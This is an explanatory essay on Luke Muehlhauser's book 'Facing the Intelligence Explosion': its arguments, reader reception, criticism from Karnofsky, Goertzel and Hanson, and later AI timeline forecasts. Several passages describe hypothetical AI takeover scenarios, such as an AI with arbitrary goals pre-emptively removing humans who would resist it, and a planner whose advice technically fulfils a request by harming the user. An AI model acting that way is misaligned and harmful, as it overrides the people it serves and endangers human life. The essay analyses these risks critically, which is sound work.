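# Luke Muehlhauser's Facing the Intelligence Explosion and how its case has aged

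## What the book is and what it argues

Luke Muehlhauser's *Facing the Intelligence Explosion* (2013) is a short popular book about machines that become more intelligent than people. He wrote it while running the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit in Berkeley, California, that studied the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The book has 15 chapters and, according to Goodreads, 91 pages in its Kindle edition. Muehlhauser argues that machines will surpass human intelligence sometime this century, that the result will be disastrous by default, and that people must therefore learn to make such machines safe before anyone builds one.

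I. J. Good, a British statistician, set out the idea in the book's title in 1965, in a paper the *Bibliography* lists as "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Muehlhauser's quotation stops before this condition, although it is the main concern of the book. The argument depends mostly on the definition, since anything that beats people at all intellectual tasks also beats them at AI research.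 Whether and when anyone can build such a machine are separate questions.

### The author and the publication

Muehlhauser had been an evangelical Christian. In *My Own Story*, the first chapter, he describes losing his faith, starting a blog called Common Sense Atheism, and wondering how he could have felt so sure of things for which he had no evidence. Pursuing that question led him in mid-2010 to LessWrong, a website about human reasoning and its failures, where he read Good's paragraph. He spent a week looking for counterarguments, then accepted that an intelligence explosion was likely if scientific progress continued. He quit his job in Los Angeles, moved to Berkeley as a visiting fellow of the institute, and soon became its executive director, a post he held from 2011 to 2015 according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In *About*, a later note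 on the book's website, he writes that he next became a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker.

Muehlhauser starts with his life story because he thinks facts about an author's psychology are some evidence of how far to trust the author. He describes the suspicion he expects, that he lost one cosmic mission and went looking for another. He grants that it is partly true and asks readers to judge the arguments.

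The chapters began as essays on a website called *Facing the Singularity*. "Singularity" is the older and looser name for an intelligence explosion, and Muehlhauser said his case did not depend on the "accelerating change" version made famous by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. The web version of *Why Spock is Not Rational* (2011) is dated 30 November 2011, and the essays continued through 2012. The Computer History Museum's *Luke Muehlhauser*, a biography from those years, lists the work under its first title. The title changed with the ebook, which MIRI announced on 13 April 2013 in *Facing the Intelligence Explosion ebook* (2013). MIRI let buyers choose their own price and promised the proceeds to its research.

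The book opens with an autobiographical chapter, followed by four chapters on rationality and one on the biases that distort thinking about AI. Muehlhauser defines intelligence in chapter 7, then argues in chapters 8 and 9 that machines can match human minds and then exceed them. In chapter 10 he warns against flinching from unwelcome conclusions, which he presents in chapters 11 to 13. In the last two chapters he offers a remedy and describes what success would look like. Many of the longer passages are quotations from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, whose essays Muehlhauser was condensing for newcomers.

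### Why it starts with rationality

In *From Skepticism to Technical Rationality*, Muehlhauser calls his understanding of rationality "the main reason" he takes machine superintelligence seriously. He uses the word "rationality" in a technical sense that covers both the rules of logic, probability theory and decision theory for how people ought to reason and choose, and psychological research on how they actually do.

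Muehlhauser wants readers to agree on the rules of reasoning before he discusses AI. Otherwise, he writes in *Why Spock is Not Rational*, two people will get stuck on a factual dispute and find out only later that they disagree about how to know facts. In *The Laws of Thought*, he expects readers who skip this step to believe that human intelligence runs on magic, that a machine grows more benevolent as it grows more intelligent, or that it is simple to specify what humans want. His later argument requires all three beliefs to be false.

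*The Laws of Thought* also contains the one piece of mathematics that matters later. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome according to how much an agent desires it. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by the probability of each outcome. Muehlhauser's example is a parent with an injured leg who considers sending a young daughter across a freeway to buy ice cream. The ice cream is worth 40 units and has a 60% chance of arriving. The daughter's death is worth −274,000 units and has a 5% chance. If everything else adds up to zero, the expected utility is

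0.6 × 40 + 0.05 × (−274,000) = 24 − 13,700 = −13,676,

and the parent should do something else. Muehlhauser rests the rule on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. They assumed a few axioms about preferences, for example that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Such an agent can act consistently with its own preferences only by maximizing expected utility. To human readers Muehlhauser offers this as advice. He also uses it as his model of a machine: when he predicts what a superhuman AI would do, he asks which action maximizes its expected utility.

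*The Crazy Robot's Rebellion* (2011) catalogues errors in human reasoning. Its main example is an experiment in which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described to students an outspoken philosophy graduate named Linda. The students ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more likely than "bank teller", which cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Adding detail to a story makes it more convincing but less probable.

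*Not Built to Think About AI* (2011) applies such findings to AI. People judge how likely an event is by how easily examples come to mind. In a 1978 study, subjects thought that accidents killed about as many people as disease, though disease killed sixteen times as many. Muehlhauser points out that every example of superhuman AI that comes to mind is from fiction, and that fiction needs a fight either side could win. So people picture human resistance fighters in the ruins, as in the *Terminator* films, when a real defeat might leave everyone dead.

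This preparation gives a reader good reason to distrust a gut feeling that the whole subject is absurd, but it does not show that the feeling is wrong, since a biased judgment can still be correct. The lesson of the Linda experiment also applies to Muehlhauser's own case, which requires several claims to all be true and is therefore less probable than any one of them.

### The premises

Before he makes the case, Muehlhauser fixes what he means by intelligence. In *Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"* he starts from a collection of 71 definitions by the AI researcher Shane Legg, who boiled them down to an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Muehlhauser finds one fault with this. If Bill Gates gave him ten billion dollars, he could achieve far more goals in far more environments, and nobody would say that he had become more intelligent. So he divides by resources:

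intelligence = optimization power ÷ resources used.

He calls the result "efficient cross-domain optimization". Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, fails the cross-domain part because it would be helpless if dropped in a lake. Muehlhauser gives no units for either half of the fraction, so the definition can clarify what people mean by intelligence but cannot measure it. The definition does not require consciousness or good intentions, and an agent with any level of intelligence in this sense could have any goal.

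The case itself then has six steps. Muehlhauser does not number them, and his chapters take them in a slightly different order.

1. Thinking is information processing, so machines can do it.
2. The human level is no ceiling.
3. An AI that can improve AI creates a feedback loop, which leaves human abilities far behind.
4. Most goals an AI could have are not our goals, and would lead it to remove us.
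5. Nothing in physics guarantees that anything will rescue us.
6. People must therefore solve the problem of safety before they build superhuman AI.

### From human-level machines to an explosion

*Superstition in Retreat* argues that machines can think. People once explained lightning, disease and life by magic, and gave up each explanation when science found a better one. Muehlhauser sees the belief that human intelligence is special as one of the last of these magical explanations. He describes a cartoon from a 1999 book by Kurzweil, in which a man frantically tapes up signs naming tasks that only humans can do, while the signs for tasks that machines have mastered fall to the floor. The sign for driving was still on the wall in 1999, but machines could drive by the time Muehlhauser wrote. He also cites Adam, a robot that in 2009 formed its own hypotheses about yeast, tested them and made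 original discoveries. Since "human meat is not the only platform for information processing", he concludes that human-level AI must come if scientific progress continues. This is a good case that such a machine is possible. Whether people will build one depends on continued scientific progress, and he does not examine how much progress it would take.

In *Plenty of Room Above Us* he turns to what lies beyond the human level, which he regards as an accident of evolution, fixed by such things as the size of skull that fits through a birth canal. Einstein seems vastly more intelligent than a village idiot, but the gap between the village idiot and a mouse is far larger. Muehlhauser lists five advantages that a machine could have over a brain:

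- Speed. Nerve fibres carry signals at 75 metres per second or slower, and a machine can pass them along about four million times faster. (Four million times 75 metres per second is the speed of light.)
- Serial depth. The brain cannot quickly perform a computation that needs more than about a hundred steps in sequence, so it relies on doing many things in parallel. A machine can do both.
- Computational resources. Skull size and metabolism limit the brain, while an AI could fill a building or a city.
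- Rationality. Engineers can design a machine from the start to approximate ideal reasoning, which human brains do not.
- Access to its own workings. People can barely inspect or edit their own mental processes, and a program can do both.

The speed figure compares how fast signals travel and does not mean that a machine would think four million times faster. For Muehlhauser's purpose, it is enough that machines have none of these human limits.

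Muehlhauser describes the feedback loop in chapter 13, *Intelligence Explosion*. He first compares humans with chimpanzees. The two share 99% of their coding DNA, and an observer who watched the first humans appear might have expected a modest gain, perhaps 50%, over other apes. Instead humans domesticated crops, which led to settled life and trade, then writing (to track debts), specialized work, science and space travel. Blind evolution had produced a small change in brain design that had enormous effects, and a designer with foresight could search for such changes much more efficiently. An AI might also be able to rewrite its own mental algorithms, which humans still cannot do.

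Around 1980, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built EURISKO, an early program that could improve itself. It could modify its own heuristics, the rules of thumb it used to search for discoveries, and also the rules it used to find new heuristics. Its first improvements helped it find a few more, but then it stalled. Muehlhauser, quoting Yudkowsky, explains that the program's abilities were so far below human ones that each round of improvement opened up only a few further opportunities, which it soon exhausted. On this account, a new AI would stall in the same way, so its human designers would have to keep improving it until its own improvements were large enough to lead to others and sustain the process.

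The argument depends on there being a threshold past which gains compound instead of fading. EURISKO is a real case of gains fading. Muehlhauser's example of compounding is humans, a looser parallel than he needs, because our ancestors made their gains over thousands of years and without redesigning their own brains. He does not estimate where the threshold lies or how quickly an AI would advance once past it.

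### Why most goals end badly

Muehlhauser argues that a machine of this kind would be dangerous even without malice. In *Not Built to Think About AI* he considers two arbitrary goals, proving the Riemann hypothesis (a famous problem in mathematics) and maximizing oil production. Either goal gives an AI a use for more matter and energy, and, as Yudkowsky put it, "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". The AI would foresee that people would resist, and the action with the highest expected utility would be to remove that threat before anyone could respond. Muehlhauser mentions an engineered virus and existing nuclear weapons as possible means, but adds that he does not think either particular scenario is likely.

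Nobody proposes to give an AI a random goal, however, so the danger remains only if people who try hard to choose a good goal will also fail. Muehlhauser argues that they will in *Value is Complex and Fragile*, using a thought experiment of Yudkowsky's. He asks people who imagine an advanced AI as a very capable butler to imagine an Outcome Pump instead. The user types a wish into this mindless device, which makes that outcome more probable. It also has a Regret Button, which turns back time.

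Your mother is trapped in a burning building, and you can't reach her because you are in a wheelchair. You wish for the pump to get her out of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her high into the air, which gets her out of the building but kills her.

You press the Regret Button and wish for her to get out without the building blowing up. She falls from a window and breaks her neck.

After a dozen more attempts, you have learned to be precise. You ask that within ten minutes your mother be sitting comfortably in the chair beside you, with no physical or mental damage, and you define "mother" as the woman who shares half your genes and gave birth to you. Thirteen firemen rush into the house. One finds her and sets her down in the chair, unhurt, but the other twelve end up dead or crippled.

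You never thought to mention the firemen because, Muehlhauser argues, no brain contains a list of everything its owner wants. People recognize a bad outcome when they see or imagine it, but they cannot write out all such judgments in advance, because events can go too many ways. Adding clauses to the wish does not help for long, since a more powerful pump has more ways to produce the same result. For example, a nuclear weapon would also increase the distance between your mother and the centre of the building. Giving the pump the whole system by which you judge outcomes would work, so Muehlhauser concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human value system".

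Leaving out one part of that system could ruin the result. Suppose a mind has nearly all human values but lacks boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It might find the single best experience and replay it forever. Another mind might value discovery and achievement but not the experience of them, and fill the universe with real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy. Muehlhauser claims that more than one such omission would be fatal on its own, but not that every omission would be.

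The story makes the wisher's task easier by including a Regret Button, which real life doesn't have. But it also makes the task harder, because the pump doesn't understand people at all, and the story shows only a list of written instructions failing. A machine that picked up human judgment in some other way would be a different case. Muehlhauser allows for this possibility. He says that a brain is finite, and that an AI with a complete map of it could in principle compute which outcomes the brain's owner would approve of. In 2013 nobody had such a map or a substitute for it, and he concluded that any superhuman AI people built then would have a disastrously incomplete set of values.

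### No rescue, and safety first

Readers may feel at this point that something would surely intervene. Muehlhauser prepares them for this reaction in *Don't Flinch Away*, where he tells the story of Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese lieutenant who stayed at his post on a Philippine island until 1974 because he could not bear to believe that Japan had lost the war. Muehlhauser advises readers to picture the unwelcome possibility and what they would do about it before weighing the evidence. In *No God to Save Us* (2012), he writes that he once thought God would not allow human extinction, and that others put the same trust in democracy or technology. The laws of physics contain no such protection. This shows only that extinction is possible, but it removes a reason for leaving the problem alone.

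Muehlhauser draws his conclusion in *The AI Problem, with Solutions*. He compares humanity to a boulder balanced on a mountain peak, which must roll down one side or another. He argues that AI safety research is in a race with capability research, which is pulling ahead because it gets more effort. The first superhuman AI has to be safe, he writes, "for we may not get a second chance". He wants safety research to overtake capability research, a policy he calls differential intellectual progress.

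If it does, people would live in a world without involuntary limits such as pain, ageing and death, according to the last chapter, *Engineering Utopia*. Machines would assemble goods atom by atom, and there would be simulated worlds to live in. Muehlhauser calls this a bare minimum and expects the actual future to be very different.

### No chapter on dates

None of the book's 15 chapters examines when the events it predicts will happen or how earlier forecasts of AI turned out, and the bibliography has no study of past forecasts. Muehlhauser's main date is "sometime this century", which he states without deriving. *Superstition in Retreat* discusses people who said machines would never do something and then watched them do it, but the book doesn't mention people who predicted thinking machines too early.

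Muehlhauser touches on timing in a few places. In *Plenty of Room Above Us* he refers in passing to how far machines will surpass people at chess and driving "in another twenty years". In *Engineering Utopia* he quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who counted nine doublings of the world economy under hunting and gathering, seven under farming, and ten so far under industry. Hanson wrote that if eras tend to last for similar numbers of doublings, a new one seems overdue. The pattern rests on three cases and does not yield a date, and Hanson himself called its cause unknown.

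Most of the book's argument, including its claims about whether machines can think and whether their goals would match ours, does not depend on when advanced AI arrives. Its call to act at once does depend on timing, because capability research's lead over safety research is much more alarming if advanced AI is twenty years away than if it is eighty.

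## What readers and critics said at the time

Muehlhauser put his chapters online one at a time and invited comments in a LessWrong thread called the *Facing the Intelligence Explosion discussion page*. People there responded to the book itself, but the most detailed objections of those years came from people arguing with the institute he led. Those objections also apply to the book because it makes the same case.

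### Comments on the chapters

Readers liked the writing. One found the chatty style much easier to read than Muehlhauser's formal essays on the same subjects, though the essays defined their terms more precisely. Another thought the chapter on Spock was introductory enough to share on Facebook. More than one reader asked who the site was for. Muehlhauser said he would try to answer that later, and that he wished he had more time to test chapters on an audience.

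Muehlhauser revised the text as comments came in. He had called the arrival of superhuman machines the most important event in Earth's history, and he changed the line after a reader asked whether it outranked the origin of life. A reader also suggested the last chapter's warning that its utopia is only a lower bound. He withdrew the first version of "Intelligence Explosion", the chapter on self-improving machines, because he wasn't happy with it, and a reader thought the rewrite was much better.

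Muehlhauser defined intelligence as optimization power divided by the resources an agent uses. Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the institute, suggested dividing by the resources the agent starts with instead, because a capable agent will acquire more as a step towards its goals. Under Muehlhauser's formula, an AI that takes over a data centre could score lower as a result. Muehlhauser accepted the point but left the text unchanged because the qualification would break the flow.

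One reader told Muehlhauser that his proposed solution sounded hopeless because people are very bad at containing the harms of a new technology in advance. People had failed to deal with the side effects of energy production even with decades to do it, the reader wrote, and AI would arrive "in a heartbeat by comparison". The reader accepted the book's diagnosis but drew a bleaker conclusion, and also found a real gap in the argument. Muehlhauser says that safety research must overtake capability research, but he says little about why people would manage this when they have failed at easier things.

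Another reader finished *Plenty of Room Above Us* and asked, "but now what?" Muehlhauser replied that the series was not done, and he later added a chapter on solutions. A third reader tried the exercise in *Don't Flinch Away*, which is to imagine that an unwelcome idea is true and plan for it, but found no comfort in it. This reader wrote that anyone who accepted that an intelligence explosion was close would have to abandon every other cause and interest to work on it.

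One reader also objected to the new title, arguing that the book was emotional but "intelligence explosion" had no emotional appeal, while science fiction and Kurzweil had spent decades making "singularity" famous. The reader understood that MIRI wanted some distance from the hype, but thought the old title would sell more copies.

### The charge of religion

One commenter said the most common criticism of the whole idea was that "it's like a religion." Several readers therefore worried that the book's opening, in which the author loses his faith, might suggest that he had simply found a new one. Another reader thought the opening did little harm, since most of the audience would be atheists.

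Muehlhauser anticipated the charge in *My Own Story*. He asks readers to judge the arguments, but says the charge doesn't quite describe what happened, because he doesn't recall feeling that Christ's return was imminent or that he personally had to save every soul. He also appeals to his record, saying that readers of his atheism blog who had thought the subject "pretty kooky" looked at it again because he took it seriously, and that the institute promoted him quickly partly because its staff had seen him admit mistakes.

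Muehlhauser's appeal to his record is his weakest answer, because loyal readers and like-minded colleagues are not independent witnesses. He is right to ask readers to judge the arguments. A resemblance between two stories does not show that either is false, and the argument about machines does not depend on who finds it attractive.

The religious material drew objections from some readers. A commenter with a biochemistry degree, who rejected evolution, objected to Muehlhauser's use of creationists as an example of self-deception. The commenter wrote that it would put off a large part of the American public, and that the story of the Japanese soldier in the same chapter made the point without offending anyone. Others told Muehlhauser to look for his Creator while there was still time.

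### How far the book reached

No major newspaper or magazine appears to have reviewed the book. Its readers seem to have come mostly from LessWrong and related communities, and some helped spread it. Muehlhauser credits Florent Berthet with the French translation and David Althaus and Dominik Seitz with the German one. Several chapters also appeared in Swedish, and there was a podcast.

By February 2026, *Facing the Intelligence Explosion* averaged about 3.8 out of five stars on Goodreads, from 183 ratings and 18 written reviews. Opinion depended a good deal on what readers already knew. One reviewer called the book a "new weapon of choice" for persuading others that AI matters, while a software professional found every point in it trivial. An admiring reviewer estimated that a third of the text was quotation. A 2018 reviewer complained that Muehlhauser gives his main idea, that safety lags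 behind capability, only a chapter or two and hardly any analysis. The longest review came from a reader who found the material on human values convincing and distressing. This reader disliked how Muehlhauser often described success as "winning", because the word suggests that either people or machines must lose.

The documentary maker James Barrat published a book on the same danger later in 2013. In *Our Final Invention*, a review of the book on Scientific American's blog network, the reviewer wrote that the argument had so far been confined mainly to science fiction and "a small circle of scholars and enthusiasts", so Muehlhauser's book had evidently not brought it to a wider audience.

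### Karnofsky and the tool objection

In May 2012, while the essays were still appearing, Holden Karnofsky explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped to run, would not recommend the institute to donors. Karnofsky (2012) made three objections to the institute's reasoning and several more to the organisation.

Karnofsky put the chance of catastrophe above 90% even if the institute built a superhuman AI with goals meant to suit humanity, and a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people checked the argument that those goals were safe. Even with decades of practice, cryptographers often prove a scheme secure and later find that the proof was wrong or that they had defined "secure" wrongly. He thought that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way. The book's own claim that value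 is fragile supports his objection to its remedy, because if one omission can ruin the future, it is very risky to rely on a theory that must be right the first time.

His best-known objection was that an AI need not act at all. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. Karnofsky described the general pattern in two steps:

1. Calculate which action A would maximize some quantity P, given a set of data D.
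2. Report A to the user, with its likely consequences.

He called such a program a tool. An agent has the same first step, but its second step is to carry out A. Where programmers can separate the steps, they can choose to build the tool, and its instructions give it no reason to deceive anyone. This matters for the book because Muehlhauser assumes an agent when he predicts what a superhuman AI will do by asking which action maximizes its expected utility.

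Some people had told Karnofsky that developers would build agents anyway, to get ahead of their rivals. He answered that such reckless developers would also ignore a theory of safe goals, so the right defence against them was security.

He also thought the institute's scenario required too many specific things to happen. In his view, more limited AI might first change the world so much that any theory written in 2012 would be useless. He compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use, and thought it more than 90% likely that its distinction between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" goals would prove irrelevant or meaningless.

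Karnofsky thought the organisation had few impressive endorsements or achievements. It had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, when its budget was $541,080. He particularly doubted its claim to special insight into rationality. He had enjoyed Yudkowsky's essays on the subject, but said that good essays about basketball do not show that their writer can play. This criticism applies directly to Muehlhauser's book because four of its chapters condense those essays and he gives rationality as his main reason for believing the rest.

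Muehlhauser read a draft of Karnofsky's critique and largely agreed with it. He told Karnofsky that the complaints were either correct, especially those about the institute's past competence, or mistaken for reasons the institute had never clearly explained in writing. Karnofsky counted this reply in the institute's favour.

Yudkowsky answered the tool objection in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, with contributions from Muehlhauser and the researcher Carl Shulman. He argued that "just make suggestions" is much harder to turn into a safe program than to say in English. A planner that handles any problem cannot examine every possible action, so its designers must decide how it searches, how it models the world and what counts as a good answer. People may also be unable to check the result. For example, if a program proposes a DNA sequence for a protein meant to cure cancer, nobody can confirm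 by inspection that the protein will fold as predicted.

Designers could require a program to give answers that the user understands and that prove accurate. Yudkowsky used a LessWrong commenter's example to show how this might fail. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that the patient will inevitably die soon, and the patient commits suicide. This eliminates the disease at no cost and makes the prediction accurate. The example resembles the Outcome Pump in Muehlhauser's book, except that the machine only gives advice.

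Yudkowsky also denied that software normally waits for human approval. Cars apply stability control without the driver's approval, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. Asking a person is often too slow or too expensive.

Yudkowsky's reply shows that a tool would need careful safety work, but not that it would be as dangerous as an agent, and he allowed that a tool might turn out to be the better design. His remark about cars and trading programs is more damaging, because it gives a commercial reason to build agents even if tools are safer.

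### Karnofsky's change of mind

Four years later, Karnofsky had become an advocate of work on AI risk and was helping to lead Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that Muehlhauser had joined. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) explained that he had wrongly assumed AI researchers had strong reasons for being unconcerned and did not bother to state them. He now believed that no established field had expertise on AI risk.

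Karnofsky described how this happened in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He moved to San Francisco in 2013, met people who worked in AI, and found that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the risks or afraid of looking unserious. He skimmed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* before its release in 2014 and thought its message very similar to MIRI's, though stated more clearly and carefully, so he expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead, public figures praised it, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that giving machines the right values was a real problem. Muehlhauser's book had made much the same case a year earlier and had no comparable effect.

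Karnofsky had also come to doubt his argument about tools. He saw no AI researchers using it. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, looked like it might make effective agents easier to build than effective tools. Deep learning, which trains large artificial neural networks, made it very hard to see how a program reached its answers. He still saw some potential in the tool approach, and said he was not certain he had been right to change his mind.

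His reversal is good evidence that expert silence had been a poor guide. It is weaker evidence for the book's conclusions, since an argument can be wrong even if experts have no rebuttal to it.

### Goertzel and the missing argument

Ben Goertzel, who chaired the AI company Novamente, agreed with Muehlhauser that superhuman AI was likely this century and could be dangerous. But he rejected what he called the institute's "Scary Idea," the stronger claim that an advanced AI built without a rigorous theory of safe goals is almost certain to kill everyone. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), an exchange of letters from January to March of that year, he said he had asked people at the institute for years to justify this claim, and that they kept telling him a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly be unfriendly. Goertzel found this irrelevant because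 nobody planned to build a random mind. He wanted to build one with a roughly human-like design and benevolent goals, then raise it with care and bring it into society.

Muehlhauser conceded the main complaint, writing that the Scary Idea was a common view at the institute but that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it, at least not to his satisfaction. He planned to write up whatever he still believed after working through the argument. The book does address carefully chosen goals, but only through the Outcome Pump, an informal story. That story also mostly does not apply to Goertzel's proposal, because his machine would learn what people want by living among them rather than depend on a written list.

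Muehlhauser and Goertzel also disagreed about whether a very intelligent machine could keep an absurd goal, such as reshaping every molecule into an image of Mickey Mouse. Muehlhauser thought a machine with that goal would be unlikely to change it. He relied on work by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who had argued that advanced AIs would tend to develop certain drives whatever their goals. Goertzel answered that real minds may never run purely on explicit goals, which take too much computation to pursue. He suspected such a machine would drift towards something more sensible, but admitted he had no rigorous argument for this. He also thought Omohundro's reasoning held only for a population of separate AIs competing for resources. Muehlhauser then dropped the Mickey Mouse example and left readers to decide.

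Goertzel made a more precise criticism of the rationality behind the book, arguing that the theorems that single out probability theory as the correct way to reason assume conditions that only a mind with unlimited computing power could meet. Muehlhauser answered that a limited mind can approximate the ideal, and that science succeeds because it approximates it better than faith or tradition does. Goertzel replied that no theorem shows which approximation is best when computing power is scarce. He was right about the mathematics, and this weakens the book's argument from ideal reasoners to actual machines. It weakens the practical advice less, since people can learn to avoid the Linda error without a theorem about limited minds.

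### Doubts about the explosion itself

Other critics questioned whether AI would improve its own intelligence as quickly as the book suggests. Robin Hanson wrote a response to a 2012 book chapter by Muehlhauser and his colleague Anna Salamon, and the editors printed the two together. Hanson also debated Yudkowsky at greater length, and that debate later became a free ebook. A writer at Econlib, an economics website, sided with Hanson in the debate, arguing that superintelligence, if it came, would come gradually and in many places, without a sudden leap that gave the first developer a dramatic advantage. Muehlhauser's warning that there may be no second chance depends on such a leap. If progress were gradual, people could discover failures in weaker systems and correct them.

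The same writer doubted that intelligence leads to more intelligence, because smarter creatures show no clear tendency to make themselves even smarter. Muehlhauser would answer that a program can edit its own code, while animals cannot edit their own brains. That difference is real, but it doesn't show how much the editing would achieve.

A sceptic on LessWrong argued that greater intelligence might achieve little, because discovery depends heavily on luck and many discoveries came to people looking for something else. The sceptic compared greater intelligence to a brighter searchlight, which helps only if its reach grows faster than the distance to the next discovery. Learning also takes slow contact with the world, the sceptic argued, so a simulated toddler with an internet connection would not soon become a master manipulator, and there was little reason to think a stranger kind of program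 would do better. The sceptic also asked why no program had yet taught itself chess from the rules alone, which programs have since done.

One commenter drew on computer science to argue that a self-improving machine might soon meet diminishing returns, because designing circuits and managing memory involve problems for which nobody knows a method that stays fast as the problems grow. But the commenter also pointed out that the theory behind this argument concerns how difficulty grows with size, and the problems that matter in practice may be small enough to solve anyway.

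Others replied that evolution had produced human intelligence by trial and error, and that a machine could use the same method much faster. One thought the debate missed part of the danger, because even an AI that could not improve itself might do enormous harm if it understood the world well and could spread to existing computers.

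## How Muehlhauser's views on timing and remedies changed

The book says only that the intelligence explosion will come "sometime this century". Muehlhauser also wrote several studies of timing, first at MIRI and then at Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), and he remained very unsure about dates throughout. His remedies changed much more: in the book he asked for mathematical research and donations, and by 2023 he was proposing laws.

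### Early caution about dates

In their 2012 chapter, Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that human-level AI had a substantial chance of arriving before 2100. They distrusted experts' forecasts of when it would arrive because AI researchers had a long history of confident predictions that failed. They thought it misguided to be 90% confident either that it would arrive within a decade or that it would not arrive this century.

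Salamon and Muehlhauser also warned against projecting past progress forward at a constant rate. A man who digs 100 metres of ditch a day needs 100 days to dig ten kilometres, but he will finish far sooner if 20 others join him. They suggested measuring progress per unit of research effort, since effort might suddenly grow.

A month after the ebook came out, several journalists were writing about AI timelines, and one had predicted human-level AI by 2040. Muehlhauser responded by discussing timing at greater length in a MIRI post, *When Will AI Be Created?* (2013). According to the discussion notes *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, he suspected that surveys of experts reached too many optimists. Hardware trends were little help because AI also needs software, which improves unevenly. He concluded that nobody should be confident that human-level AI would take less than 30 years, or that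 it would take more than a hundred.

Others were willing to give a number. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* includes a 2013 estimate by Fallenstein and Mennen, who reasoned mainly from the age of the field. Researchers had been trying to build human-level AI for about 60 years, and Fallenstein and Mennen's model gave a median of about 60 more years before a clear sign that it was imminent. The method uses no information about how AI works, which shows how little evidence forecasters had.

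### The study of 95 predictions

Some of the evidence for this distrust came from MIRI's own circle. MIRI had commissioned two researchers to collect public predictions of when AI would arrive, which Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University and Kaj Sotala of MIRI then sorted and analysed. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012) reported their results for 95 predictions. The experts contradicted one another, and the most common prediction was that AI lay 15 to 25 years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the suspicion that people predict AI will arrive shortly before the end of their own lives. Their most quoted finding was that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts.

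That last finding was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to an error in building and reading a spreadsheet. Her main clue was that the public dataset did not divide people into experts and non-experts. Sotala (2016) agreed in a post with the same title, explaining that a misunderstanding about what his data codes meant had let a false conclusion into the paper. Two months after Grace's post, Muehlhauser removed a phrase about experts and novices from one of his own pages.

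The correction removes a reason to think that experts know no more than anyone else, but it doesn't show that they know more. Experts still disagree, and the predictions still cluster. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, an edited version of the collection, people writing before and after 2000 predicted that AI was about the same number of years away. One would expect this if many of them were choosing a comfortable distance instead of estimating a date.

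### Muehlhauser's own forecast

In *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, written at Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2015) complained that forecasters rarely say what they are forecasting. He suggested defining human-level AI as a machine that can do 95% of the occupations in US labour statistics at least as well as the median worker paid to do them. The definition lets the machine have up to six months of training for each job and cost up to 10,000 times as much as the worker.

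Muehlhauser found only one survey of a sensibly chosen group of AI scientists, the hundred most cited. The median answers gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2024, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 90% chance by 2070. The answers varied enormously, with a standard deviation of 110 years for the 50% date. He placed very little weight on the usual alternative, estimating how much computation a brain does and when computers will match it cheaply. Estimates for the brain differed by many orders of magnitude, and most AI scientists he had spoken to expected software to be the bottleneck.

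His own 70% confidence interval for the arrival of human-level AI was 10 to 120 years. He called it unstable, and said that if he forgot his answer and someone asked again, he might well say 15 to 90 years. But he confidently predicted that human-level AI would not arrive within ten years.

Muehlhauser also revisited his 2013 post, which had listed events that might upset any forecast. One was a tipping point in incentives, where AI becomes profitable enough to attract large investments. He said one could argue that this was already happening when he wrote the post.

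### How bad the early forecasts were

In *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) went back to the original sources for the field's early promises, which people often cite to dismiss predictions of AI. He concluded that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that later writers often exaggerate it.

A much-quoted 1970 article in *Life* magazine has the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it. The article also claimed that a robot called Shakey could travel about the moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Writers also often quote Herbert Simon's 1960 prediction that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Simon went on to say that people would keep an advantage in many jobs, so he may not have meant human-level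 AI. A 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists found more divided views, with 27% expecting human-level machines within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later.

Some early forecasts were far too optimistic, including those of I. J. Good, whose idea gave the book its title. In 1959 Good guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of one and a half, which put it between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he guessed 1978. In 1965, in the article that Muehlhauser's book quotes, he thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not before the end of the twentieth century. By 1970 he expected one in about 1994, give or take ten years. The book presents Good's argument but leaves out his dates. His argument about what such a machine would do may still be sound, but his record is a reason to be cautious about predicting that one will arrive soon.

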